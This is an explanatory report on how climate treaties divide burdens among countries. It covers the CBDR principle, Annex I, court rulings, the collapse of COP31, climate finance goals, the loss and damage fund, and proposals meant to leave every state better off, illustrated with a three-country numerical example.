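| Share of world total | Annex I, 1990 | Annex I, 2024 | Other countries, 1990 | Other countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 61% | 30% | 39% | 70% |
| Economic output, adjusted for prices | 72% | 42% | 28% | 58% |

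China accounts for much of the change. Its output per head rose from less than $400 in 1992 to about $13,000 in 2024, and its share of the world's fossil CO2 emissions rose from about 11 per cent in 1990 to 32 per cent. Its greenhouse gas emissions per head are now one and a half times those of the EU. Lemmet adds that China's total emissions to date match Europe's. But China has about three times as many people as the EU, so its total per person is much smaller.

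The annexes have changed little since 1992. Turkey left Annex II, the donor list, in 2002, and Malta and Cyprus joined Annex I after entering the EU. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD in the 1990s but were not added to either annex. Lemmet, a former French ambassador for the environment, counts 24 countries outside the donor list that are now at least as rich as Greece, the poorest country on it.

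One reason is that the convention allows the parties to change the lists only with the approval of the country concerned, and it sets no income or emissions level at which a country has to join. A country that joins takes on duties and gets little in return. Lemmet says China can still draw on environmental funds for developing countries. She also credits Chinese and Brazilian diplomats with holding the G77 together, although its members' interests have diverged. China announced in September 2025 that it would seek no new special treatment in World Trade Organization talks. Lemmet describes this as renouncing developing-country status, but China still calls itself a developing country.

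European governments have an obvious interest in a longer list of donors, but on emissions the arithmetic supports their position. If only North has to cut and Middle's emissions triple, as China's did, the three countries emit 160 units. Even if North then stopped emitting entirely, the total would be 110, more than twice the cap.

Developing countries reply that developed countries never did their full share. The UN climate panel had indicated that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent between 1990 and 2020, and as a group they did not. By Lemmet's figures, United States emissions fell by only 4 per cent between 1990 and 2023, although the EU's fell by 34 per cent.

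### From Berlin to Paris

The Berlin Mandate, the 1995 decision that launched the Kyoto talks, strictly divided countries by whether they were listed in Annex I. The International Court of Justice has described Kyoto's approach as an application of common but differentiated responsibilities. But the United States Senate had made clear that it would not accept another treaty that divided countries this way.

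In Durban in 2011, the parties agreed to negotiate a new outcome with legal force that would be "applicable to all Parties". Their decision did not mention CBDR or equity, which suited the United States. But it placed the outcome "under the Convention", so developing countries could argue that CBDR still applied. Two years later in Warsaw, the parties invited every country to prepare a contribution of its own choosing.

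In a joint announcement in November 2014, the United States and China kept the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and added "in light of different national circumstances". The phrase went into the Lima decision the next month and the Paris Agreement in 2015. The wording let American negotiators say that a country's duties would now change as it grew richer, and let Chinese negotiators say that the principle had survived. The Paris Agreement still refers to developed and developing countries, but it has no annex that lists them.

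The Paris Agreement legally requires each country to submit a new national pledge (NDC) every five years, but not to achieve the target it sets. On the final day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that, under the text, developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", because a binding target might have required the Senate's consent. The secretariat read out the change as a technical correction.

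Biniaz finds it curious that the Senate's 1997 resolution apparently played no role when the first Trump administration and the Senate considered whether the United States should stay in the Paris Agreement.

### How governments justify their pledges

The parties also asked each government to explain why it considers its pledge fair. In *Countries start to explain how their climate contributions are fair* (2018), Harald Winkler and colleagues studied the first explanations. Many governments cited their small share of world emissions, and the researchers called for more rigour. Lavanya Rajamani and colleagues argued in 2021 that some common justifications, including a small share, have no basis in the principles of international environmental law.

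The small-share argument depends on where borders run. If North split into ten equal states, each would emit only 5 per cent of the total, even though nobody had changed their behaviour. Most of the world's countries could use the argument, and together they emit a great deal.

Even serious principles do not add up when each country picks its own. The table shows what the three countries may emit under four rules, with a cap of 50 units:

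| Rule | North | Middle | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Equal per-capita rights | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Historical responsibility | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Capability (income) | 20 | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Each country's favourite | 25 | 20 | 30 | 75 |

Every government in the last row can cite a recognised rule, but the world still exceeds its cap by half. The Paris system relies on later rounds of pledges to close such a gap and has no procedure for telling a particular country that its share is too large.

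The pledges are also late and uneven. A third of countries, including India, had not submitted a new one by the Belém conference in 2025, according to Lemmet. Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties failed to agree on further guidance about what pledges should contain in Antalya a year later, and postponed the item to the next conference.

### What courts have done with the principle

Courts have been more willing to ask governments how they arrived at their targets. An association of older Swiss women, who are especially at risk in heatwaves, complained that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found for the first time that a state's climate policy had violated human rights.

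The association had calculated a Swiss emissions budget from equal shares per head. Switzerland has about 0.11 per cent of the world's people, and as of 2020 the world could still emit about 400 billion tonnes of CO2 and have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming under 1.5°C. That left Switzerland with 0.44 billion tonnes. With planned cuts of 34 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2040, the country would use up its budget by about 2034.

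The Swiss government replied that no established method existed for working out a national budget and that its pledge served a similar purpose. The judges disagreed, citing the German constitutional court, which had rejected the same argument partly because of CBDR. In their view, the principle requires states to act on the basis of equity and according to their own capabilities, which a government can hardly do without putting a number on its remaining emissions. They also found that Swiss law had gaps, with no targets for 2025 to 2030, and that the country had missed its earlier target. The law required emissions to be 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, but between 2013 and 2020 they averaged only about 11 per cent below.

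The court observed that emissions under Switzerland's plans would exceed "even" an equal share per head, a lenient standard for a rich country because it ignores both income and past emissions. But the court did not make equal shares a legal rule. Governments may choose another method, but they have to quantify their emissions limits in some way. Enforcement has been slow. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that the committee of governments supervising the judgment found Switzerland's response still insufficient and asked for another report in 2026.

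In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice described CBDR as a way of sharing burdens equitably, taking into account past and current emissions, capabilities and national circumstances. The court placed states on a range from the most developed countries, which have emitted a great deal and have the means to cut emissions, to the least developed, which have done little to cause the problem and can do little about it. Between them are countries that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a lot and have the means to act. The court added that a country's status as developed or developing can change with its circumstances.

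This undermines the idea that a 1992 list settles anyone's duties today. The opinion also limits how far poor countries can take the argument from past emissions. The judges held that CBDR guides the interpretation of other obligations but creates none of its own, and that the polluter-pays principle was not part of the law they were applying. They assigned no weights to past emissions or income. Under the opinion, a state must still use due diligence in choosing its pledge, so it cannot defend any figure it likes. But the opinion does not give any state's share in tonnes, and the European court, which does require numbers, has no authority over the United States, China or India.

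### The failed Antalya pact

The COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the conference's Turkish and Australian presidents put forward in November, kept the Paris version of CBDR word for word. It also contained much that developing countries had long wanted in writing. It recalled that developed countries had missed the 25 to 40 per cent emissions cut, and acknowledged that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It did not call for a transition away from fossil fuels.

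All 27 EU member states refused to endorse the draft because of that omission. They had wanted to build on the first collective review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which governments concluded in Dubai in 2023. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the draft "a step backwards on science and ambition", according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026).

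Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists the United Kingdom and several countries highly vulnerable to climate change among the other countries that rejected the pact. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, told the meeting that the text fell short of what international law requires and that silence on fossil fuels was unacceptable. Opposition therefore came from vulnerable countries as well as rich ones.

Many other developing countries were ready to accept the draft despite its weak funding promises. The EU wanted the text to mention a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels, which Brazil had launched as a voluntary initiative after failing to win consensus a year earlier. Chatterjee and Kung, relying partly on unnamed sources, report that negotiators from the Arab and African groups, and from a group of like-minded developing countries that includes China and India, objected to putting a voluntary scheme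 into a formal decision. One negotiator argued that Europe had itself turned to Africa for gas and was in no position to lecture others about giving up fossil fuels.

Each side claimed a majority. The EU said 130 countries backed the roadmap, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries against it. The figures cannot both be right, because the convention has only 198 parties. Small island states and the least developed countries were divided, and each side seems to have counted some of them as supporters.

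Money was the other obstacle, as Australia's Chris Bowen, who led the negotiations, acknowledged in *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026). The Philippines called a target without means "a promise without a pathway". Reuters' *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal* (2026) quotes the conference president, Murat Kurum, complaining that delegates were "hung up on one word or phrase". But the missing phrase concerned whether countries that depend on oil and gas income, or hope to, must plan to give it up, and who would pay for the change. All sides could accept the draft's sentence on CBDR because it leaves both questions open.

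### The United States leaves

The United States remains a party to the convention until its one-year notice period ends on 27 February 2027. It already left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notice. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls the exit from the convention unprecedented.

A country can remove itself from Annex I by leaving the treaty, but the other parties cannot add one without its consent. Lemmet points out that once the United States has left, China will be the party with the largest past emissions. This will make China's exemption harder to defend, but the American withdrawal will also let China ask why it should take on duties that the richest large emitter has just abandoned.

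### Did the vague wording help?

The main argument for vague wording is that more countries take part. Kyoto set exact limits for fewer than forty countries, and the largest emitter among them never ratified it. Paris imposed no shares, and almost every state joined. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to the COP31 Presidency. The draft pact also credits Paris with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C in some earlier projections to around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans.

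That comparison overstates the agreement's effect. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper, which would have reduced emissions under almost any treaty, and many countries will not carry out their plans in full. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports from the UN's annual assessment that the estimate of 2.6°C is also 0.3°C higher than a comparable one from the year before. The assessment found that the American decision to abandon its pledge had raised the likely warming.

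Critics of the vague wording say that it only postponed the dispute. The quarrels in Antalya support this view. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, found widening rifts over equity and historical responsibility, 34 years after governments adopted a principle that was supposed to cover both. But a precise rule in 1992 would probably have kept the United States out from the start, and perhaps China and India too. Postponing a dispute is better than failing to get a treaty signed, provided that the delay does little harm.

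With an emissions budget, however, waiting uses up the budget. Suppose the three countries have 500 units left and together keep emitting 100 a year while they discuss what CBDR means. After five years the budget is gone, and North has used 250 units, Middle 150 and South 100. Grandfathering would have given them the same shares, although nobody agreed to it.

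## Climate finance: a promised total with no rule for who pays

Rich countries have also promised poorer ones money to cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate. Of the climate cases, this one most resembles the funds proposed for sharing AI gains, because governments are dividing a bill instead of a right to emit. They agreed on a total in 2009 and again in 2024, but not on what each country owes.

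### The promise of $100 billion a year

At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries accepted a "goal of mobilizing jointly $100 billion per year by 2020", as quoted in a presentation by Colenbrander of the research institute ODI Global. Governments later extended the goal to 2025. "Jointly" meant that only the group had made a promise, so a country that paid little was not breaking any commitment of its own. "Mobilizing" meant that donors could count private investment that their public money attracted, as well as grants and loans.

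Donors also promised that the money would be "new and additional", but governments never agreed on a baseline for measuring this. Suppose North already gives South $10 billion a year in aid and relabels $4 billion of it as climate finance because the schools it builds now have solar panels. North can then report $4 billion in climate finance without giving South any extra money. A strict test would require a donor to meet the UN's long-standing target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income as ordinary aid, and to provide its share of climate finance on top. *A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025) finds that Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden passed this test.

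By the OECD's official count, donors missed the goal in 2020 and 2021 and first reached it in 2022, with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* attributes the growth to private investment and development banks, not to money governments gave or lent directly. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) notes that public finance fell slightly in 2024, for the first time on record.

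### Official totals and lower estimates

The OECD total mostly records what donors committed in a year, not what they paid. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched the commitments with payment records for the campaign group ONE. They could trace less than half of the 2024 total:

| Climate finance in 2024 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| OECD total | 136.7 |
| Export credits and private investment | −35.1 |
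| Amounts missing from donors' own project records | −11.9 |
| Commitments in excess of payments | −29.2 |
| Payments traced (after rounding) | 60.4 |

Some of the gap reflects delays rather than broken promises. Projects take years, and about half of the unpaid commitments should still arrive. The researchers left out private investment because it has no payment records, though some may have taken place.

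Oxfam's estimates are lower still, because they count only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. If North lends South $100 without interest for ten years, and could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the loan costs North about $39. The official total includes the full $100. According to Pettinotti and colleagues, Oxfam's Jan Kowalzig and colleagues put the real value of climate finance at $28 to $35 billion a year.

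The OECD figure is a fair test of the 2009 promise, which allowed for loans and private money. Oxfam's figure better measures how much rich countries gave up. It may understate what borrowers gained, since some would have paid far higher interest elsewhere or found no lender. But a country that needs a sea wall, which earns no income, will struggle to repay even a cheap loan.

Governments have no rule for who receives the money either. Low-income countries got 7 per cent of the 2024 total. Rivera and his co-authors found that one high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar power and small local grids in developing countries combined.

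### The $300 billion goal and the question of China

Governments negotiated the next goal at COP29 in Baku in November 2024, where developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year. In the last days of the talks, many of them wanted at least $500 billion of this from rich countries, which had offered $250 billion. The parties settled on $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026) explains that the $1.3 trillion survived as a wider aim covering all public and private sources. The conference president declared the decision adopted before India's delegate, Chandni Raina, could object, and she then called the document an "optical illusion".

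After inflation, the new goal is worth less than three times the old one. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy about as much as $217 billion did in 2024. That is some 60 per cent more than donors reported for 2024.

Rich countries also wanted China and the Gulf states to pay. The case for including the Gulf states is simple, because people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are richer on average than people in Italy or Spain, which are on the 1992 list of donors. The case for including China is harder to make because its income per person is middling. China and its allies replied that the convention obliges only the listed countries to pay, and that rich countries were trying to pass on obligations they had not yet met. China said in Baku that it had provided and mobilised about $24.5 billion for other developing countries since 2016, or roughly $3 billion a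 year.

The compromise encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily and protects their status if they do. It also lets governments count all climate money from development banks toward the goal, including the part that reflects China's shareholding. Chinese money can therefore help meet the goal, even though China owes nothing under it.

### A formula for the contributors

ODI Global's researchers have calculated what each of the 23 listed donors would owe if governments did divide the $100 billion:

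fair share = (share of income + share of CO2 emissions since 1990 + share of population) ÷ 3 × $100 billion

Each share is a share of the donors' total, not the world's. Like Greenhouse Development Rights, the formula combines capability with past emissions, but it adds population, which gives every person in a rich country the same basic duty. The results for 2023 include:

| Country | Fair share | Finance provided | Provided as a share of fair share |
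|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $44.7 billion | $18.4 billion | 41% |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | $6.1 billion | 104% |
| Japan | $10.6 billion | $22.3 billion | 210% |

These figures count commitments, with loans at full value, so they overstate the contribution of Japan, which lends a great deal and expects to get much of it back. They also leave out private investment. If private investors covered $20 billion of the goal, the United States would still have provided only about half of its share of the rest.

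The American share is so large that the other donors cannot easily make up for its absence. If the United States paid nothing, each of the others would have to pay 81 per cent more to reach $100 billion. Britain's share would rise to $10.6 billion. A government that had just met its original target would be far short of the new one.

The formula suits a group of rich countries but would work badly for a wider one, because a larger population raises a country's share of the bill. If North and Middle shared the bill in the three-country example, Middle would pay 43 per cent, although its income per person is less than a sixth of North's. Without the population term, Middle would pay 27 per cent. If South joined too, it would pay slightly more than Middle under the full formula, even though South is much poorer. The designers did not intend the formula for such countries, but a government that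 wants China to contribute would need a different one.

### The loss and damage fund

"Loss and damage" is the UN's term for harm from climate change that countries have not been able to prevent or adapt to. In 1991, small island states asked for a scheme to cover such losses. Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next* reports that rich countries resisted for three decades because they feared a fund would signal liability for their past emissions and commit them to unlimited payments. In the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, governments stated that the agreement's article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. They excluded both again when they set up the fund, which they agreed to create in 2022 and launched in 2023.

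Governments "urged" developed countries to support work on loss and damage from climate change and "encouraged" others to do so "on a voluntary basis", according to *Status of resources* (2025), by the board of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD). Because donors are not liable for the damage, a country hit by a disaster has no claim to a particular sum. It has to apply for a grant, and the size of the fund depends on how much donors choose to give, not on the damage.

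Donors pledged $661 million at the launch, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), and have since raised this to $822 million. Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) reports that only $474 million was available to spend by July 2026. By then, developing countries had submitted 176 applications for a total of $2.8 billion. That month, the board declined to approve the first four, according to ActionAid USA's *A deeply frustrating experience* (2026).

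On 26 August 2026, an avalanche of ice and rock in the Himalayas caused floods in Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people and left thousands missing. Nepal asked the fund for $20 million, the most it can request for one project. The government estimated damage and economic losses at $2.7 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026). The board did not set the money aside until 22 October. A campaigner quoted in Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) said developed countries insisted that the decision must not set a precedent. Nepal still had to submit a full proposal, and a month later *Nepal’s first climate loss and damage payout falls far short of needs* (Mensah, 2026) reported that the fund had not paid any country.

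### Pledges and the adaptation target at COP31

Donors usually announce their climate spending in multi-year plans, most of which ended in 2025. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026), a Carbon Brief analysis, puts current pledges at $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Only five countries had announced new plans, and Britain was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had not, and none was expected from the United States.

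Payments have not necessarily fallen by 70 per cent. Late announcements could still raise the figure, and money directly from donor governments has made up only about a third of climate finance. In 2025 Pettinotti and colleagues expected donors to stay on course for the $300 billion goal, mainly because development banks were lending more. But the World Bank, which provided 42 per cent of the climate finance that African countries received from 2021 to 2024, has since dropped its target of devoting 45 per cent of its financing to climate.

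The main dispute over amounts at COP31 was about adaptation, which includes flood defences and drought-resistant crops. Such projects rarely earn a profit, so they depend more on public money. A year earlier in Belém, governments had called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. African countries wanted a separate agenda item on this but failed to get one (Mutsila 2026, *SA’s triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda*).

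A draft then proposed at least $120 billion a year by 2035. EconoTimes' *African Delegation Source Questions COP31 Draft’s Finance Accountability* (2026) compares this with the UN Environment Programme's estimate that developing countries will need about $305 billion. The $120 billion is three times the roughly $40 billion that rich countries had promised for 2025. Tripling what they provided in 2024 would yield only $104 billion, so the amount a promise to triple the money would deliver depends on the baseline. Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge* reports that a later draft dropped the number, and Carbon Brief reports that the conference ended without deciding on it.

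### Voluntary pledges and automatic levies

The Adaptation Fund, a small UN fund from the Kyoto period, has relied on both a levy and government pledges. It originally received 2 per cent of the credits from Clean Development Mechanism projects and sold them, which raised roughly $200 million without donor pledges. Then the price of credits collapsed and the fund had to ask governments for money. It missed its target of $300 million a year in 2023 and 2024 (Thwaites, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*, 2026). Pledges at COP31 had reached $50 million by 17 November (Lee, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*, 2026).

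A levy can therefore fail too, but it does not need each parliament to decide again every few years. It also avoids the argument over which countries count as developed, because whoever emits or flies pays. Suppose the three countries charge $1 billion for each unit of emissions and distribute the money by population. North pays $50 billion and gets back $10 billion, Middle pays and receives $30 billion, and South pays $20 billion and receives $60 billion. Nobody has to put South on a list of recipients, but North would have to accept an open-ended transfer of $40 billion a year, which rich countries have tried hardest to avoid.

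France has charged airline passengers since 2006 to help pay for medicines in poorer countries, which shows that one government can start a levy without a global treaty. But the loss and damage fund's board was divided in October 2025 over funding sources such as taxes on first-class air tickets, according to Climate Home News' *Loss and damage fund will launch call for proposals* (2025).

The most ambitious attempt was in shipping. Pacific island states wanted ships to pay for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a weaker scheme by 63 votes to 16. Ships would pay only for emissions above a limit, at $100 or $380 a tonne, and most of the money would go towards cleaner shipping. The Pacific states abstained because they thought it did too little.

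The United States threatened the scheme's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port charges. When governments met in October 2025 to adopt the scheme, they voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. Because the IMO can decide by vote, the levy's opponents needed a majority to delay it, whereas a single objection could have stopped it at a climate conference.

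## Climate proposals designed to leave every country better off

Most of the rules so far would leave some country worse off than it is today, and under consensus that country can refuse. A few lawyers, philosophers and economists have therefore started from what governments would accept and looked for a treaty under which nobody loses. (The engineer Eric Drexler has made a similar argument about the wealth that AI could create.)

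They think such a treaty is possible because of elementary economics. Someone who burns coal gets the whole benefit but bears only a tiny part of the harm, so people burn more than they would if they had to pay for the damage. Where a cut in emissions costs less than the damage it prevents, those who gain from the cut can compensate those who lose and still be better off.

### A treaty that every state would choose

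In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), Eric Posner and David Weisbach test any climate treaty by whether every country believes it would be better off, a requirement they call International Paretianism. Kelleher's review, *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, quotes them as writing that "all nations must believe themselves better off by their lights". Each government judges its own gain and may count fairness or its reputation if it cares about them, though Posner and Weisbach expect most governments to care mainly about wealth and security. They present the test as a practical constraint rather than an ethical principle.

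Suppose that each unit of emissions cuts costs $1 billion a year in any of our three countries. Halving emissions prevents $100 billion of damage a year, divided among the countries in proportion to population.

| $ billion a year | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of halving emissions | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Damage avoided | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Net gain | −15 | 15 | 50 |

Together the countries gain $50 billion, but North loses $15 billion and would refuse to join. The others can persuade it to join by paying it more than $15 billion. If South pays North $20 billion, North gains $5 billion, Middle $15 billion and South $30 billion. Posner and Weisbach accept this consequence. According to Kelleher, they write that a good treaty might well require payments to the United States from very poor and vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh.

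In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) say that requiring a climate treaty to leave every country better off rules out nearly all the major proposals, including those from governments. They think that rich people have a duty to help poor ones, but they want governments to fulfil it outside the treaty, so that the treaty can concentrate on cutting emissions as cheaply as possible. On ethical grounds, they would give extra emission rights to poor countries with a lot to lose from warming. They prefer this to equal per-capita rights, which would give many permits to populous countries with relatively little to lose. But they concede that no treaty that meets their requirement would contain either scheme.

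Kelleher objects that Posner and Weisbach conflate two ideas. Someone can believe that rich countries should pay most of the climate bill, because they can best afford it, without expecting a climate treaty to cure world inequality. The capability rules depend only on the first idea, and Posner and Weisbach argue mostly against the second.

### The objection that polluters get paid

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who debated Weisbach in a joint book, calls the result a "polluted pay" principle. In slides for a public debate, Gardiner gives what he thinks is the reasoning behind it. Countries act on climate only as far as they benefit. The most vulnerable countries benefit most and the rich, high-emitting ones least, so the rich countries will not do enough to protect the vulnerable ones. The vulnerable countries therefore have to pay the rich ones to do more.

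In the example, South pays North $20 billion, although the average person in South has a thirtieth of the income of the average person in North. The payment makes sense only if North is otherwise entitled to keep emitting 50 units, so the deal treats unrestricted emission as something North owns and can sell. The Wilson Center's *Climate Policy and Climate Ethics* (2016) reports that Gardiner also warned that governments that set ethics aside become judges in their own case.

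In a review of the joint book *Debating Climate Ethics*, Williston (2016) argues that it is unjust to take American wealth as the level below which a treaty may not push the country, because the United States grew rich partly by burning fossil fuels. He adds that the country may not gain much from cuts, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that warming beyond 2°C would affect about 90 per cent of the American economy only lightly or negligibly by 2070. Under the test, a country that suffers less from warming can demand a larger payment. If the cuts spared North no damage, the others would have to pay it at least $25 billion instead of $15 billion.

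Posner and Weisbach reply that North can refuse to take part, and a fairer treaty that it never joins does nothing for South. They say they are not defending anybody's right to pollute. Weisbach also thinks that self-interest requires much larger cuts than critics suppose. As Williston summarises his argument, warming will harm people alive today and their children and grandchildren, so on almost any plausible assumptions self-interest favours starting to cut emissions now and bringing them near zero fairly soon.

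This answers the charge that they believe in a right to pollute, but the test may still rest on a mistaken view of how governments behave. Rich countries have given some climate finance without an obvious return, which suggests that they will accept small sacrifices. Poor countries may also care about more than money. *Climate Change Justice* lets each state judge by its own standards, and South might regard paying North as an insult. If South accepts only treaties that require a sacrifice from North, and North accepts only treaties that don't, no treaty can pass, however large the gain.

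*Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty* answers that poor states have signed unfair agreements before, such as a trade agreement between the United States and several Central American countries. They have, but a government can defend a bad trade deal at home by pointing to new exports. Paying the world's richest country to pollute less would be harder to defend.

Another problem with the $100 billion, Kelleher points out, is that the promise of a gain for everyone depends on measuring harm by what people would pay to avoid it. A family with $500 cannot offer $5,000 to save its house. If we measured harm in years of healthy life instead, we would have no guarantee that every country would end up at least as well off.

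### Broome and Foley: a loan from richer descendants

Budolfson's *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change* groups the philosopher John Broome with Posner and Weisbach because all three would compensate large emitters. But *A World Climate Bank* (2016), by Broome and the economist Duncan Foley, proposes that the money come from future generations rather than Bangladesh, because future generations will suffer most from warming and will probably be richer than we are.

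People who do not exist yet cannot pay anyone, a problem Broome and Foley illustrate with two islands. Smog from Windward Island drifts to Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send a payment back. But the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, so they can reduce the smog and reward themselves by keeping some of the gifts. Similarly, we leave our descendants roads and cities as well as greenhouse gases, and we could leave them less of both.

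Suppose people today invest $100 billion in roads and buildings, and each dollar is worth $2 to people in 50 years. Today's emissions will do $100 billion of damage to those people, and spending $20 billion on wind farms and insulation would prevent all of it.

| $ billion | Change in consumption today | Roads and buildings inherited | Climate damage | Future total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 200 | −100 | 100 |
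| People today pay | −20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Future people pay | +5 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

In the last row, people today invest $25 billion less in roads. They spend $20 billion of the savings on cutting emissions and keep $5 billion for themselves. Both generations end up better off than if nobody had acted.

A world government could order this switch. In a market economy, Broome and Foley would begin with a carbon price, which makes polluting goods more expensive, harming consumers and the owners of coal and oil. Governments could use the revenue to cut other taxes, but this would probably not compensate everyone, so they would have to borrow to cover the rest. Investors who bought the new bonds would have less money for conventional projects such as roads and ships. Interest rates would rise, and the least profitable of these projects would not go ahead.

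The owners of fossil fuels would receive only what their reserves are really worth. Broome and Foley think this is less than the market value, because burning all the known reserves would wreck the economy on which their value depends.

Few governments could borrow for as long as climate change will last, so a World Climate Bank would issue bonds lasting perhaps 300 years, backed by carbon taxes or a share of national revenue. To stop countries from leaving, other governments could make membership in the bank a condition of belonging to the World Trade Organization. Because future governments would repay future bondholders, the repayments would move money among future people, who would contribute as a group by inheriting fewer roads.

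Broome and Foley do not call this just. If you harm someone every day and she pays you to stop, they write, you are both better off but the injustice remains. They deny that today's emitters have any right to compensation, and they agree that the best outcome, the row in the example where the future total reaches 200, would require a sacrifice from people alive now. They give up that outcome because negotiators have refused such sacrifices for decades.

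They also want most of the present generation's gain to go to the poor and to people who have emitted little. Governments would need a rule for dividing this gain, and rich countries might reject a small share of it as readily as they reject a large share of the cost.

The philosopher Rob Lawlor thinks the plan rests on doubtful assumptions and could harm both present and future people. One danger is that a government might borrow the money, spend it on its voters and never make the cuts. There is also a philosophical difficulty, because a large change in the economy affects who meets whom and which children are born, so we cannot say that the plan makes any particular future person better off. A summary in Broome's *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* describes a new definition of efficiency that avoids this problem but reduces the argument's practical significance.

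### Bosetti and Frankel: a formula with a limit on losses

Bosetti and Frankel (2012), in *Politically Feasible Emissions Targets to Attain 460 ppm CO2 Concentrations*, allow countries to lose a little. These two economists assume that no country will accept targets that cost it more than 1 per cent of its income over the century, with later costs discounted, or more than 5 per cent in any single period. They then build each country's targets in stages:

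1. Rich countries begin with the cuts their leaders had already announced by 2009. Most developing countries accept binding limits at once, but these only match what they would have emitted anyway. They lose nothing and can sell allowances if they do better.
2. When a developing country starts to cut, its income affects how much. Each 1 per cent difference in income per head changes the cut by 0.14 per cent, a pattern that Bosetti and Frankel found in the Kyoto targets.
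3. A correction for late development gradually pulls countries that joined late towards their 1990 emissions, so that nobody gains by polluting more before joining.
4. From about 2050, each country's emissions per head move a tenth of the way towards the world average every five years. About a third of the original gap would remain after 50 years.

Bosetti and Frankel ran the targets through an economic model and changed the starting dates when a country's losses grew too large. The European Union would cut emissions to 30 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 and 50 per cent by 2050. Latin America would start cutting below its forecast in 2020, China and India in 2025, and sub-Saharan Africa in 2050. Since countries may trade allowances, their emissions would differ somewhat from their targets:

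| Tonnes of CO2 per person | 2005 | 2020 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.4 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 8.7 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| China | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| India and its neighbours | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In 2100 the average American would still emit eight times as much as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. But Africa would gain more than 3 per cent of its income over the century by selling allowances.

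The plan would limit warming to just under 2.8°C by 2100, compared with almost 4°C without it. Even this limit would break both caps. China and the Middle East would lose more than 2 per cent of their income over the century. After 2065, some countries' costs would pass 5 per cent in a single period, and those of China and the former Soviet bloc would later exceed 11 per cent. An earlier version by Frankel stayed within both caps, but it let the concentration of CO2 reach 500 parts per million instead of 460. On these estimates, governments that insist on small losses cannot also meet the 2°C limit they endorsed in 2009. Cheaper solar and wind power have probably eased this conflict since then.

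The cost figures exclude the benefits of a cooler climate, so a country could exceed a cap and still gain overall. They are also measured against never having joined the treaty. By 2080 a member would already have rebuilt its power stations, so leaving then would probably save it less than the estimated cost of staying, although it could buy cheap fossil fuels.

The early targets rely on forecasts too, and a government can exaggerate its forecast to get a looser limit. Bosetti and Frankel propose that independent experts make the forecasts and update them every five years.

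### One gain, two baselines

All these plans measure gains and losses against a world that carries on as it is. A different baseline changes which deals leave nobody worse off.

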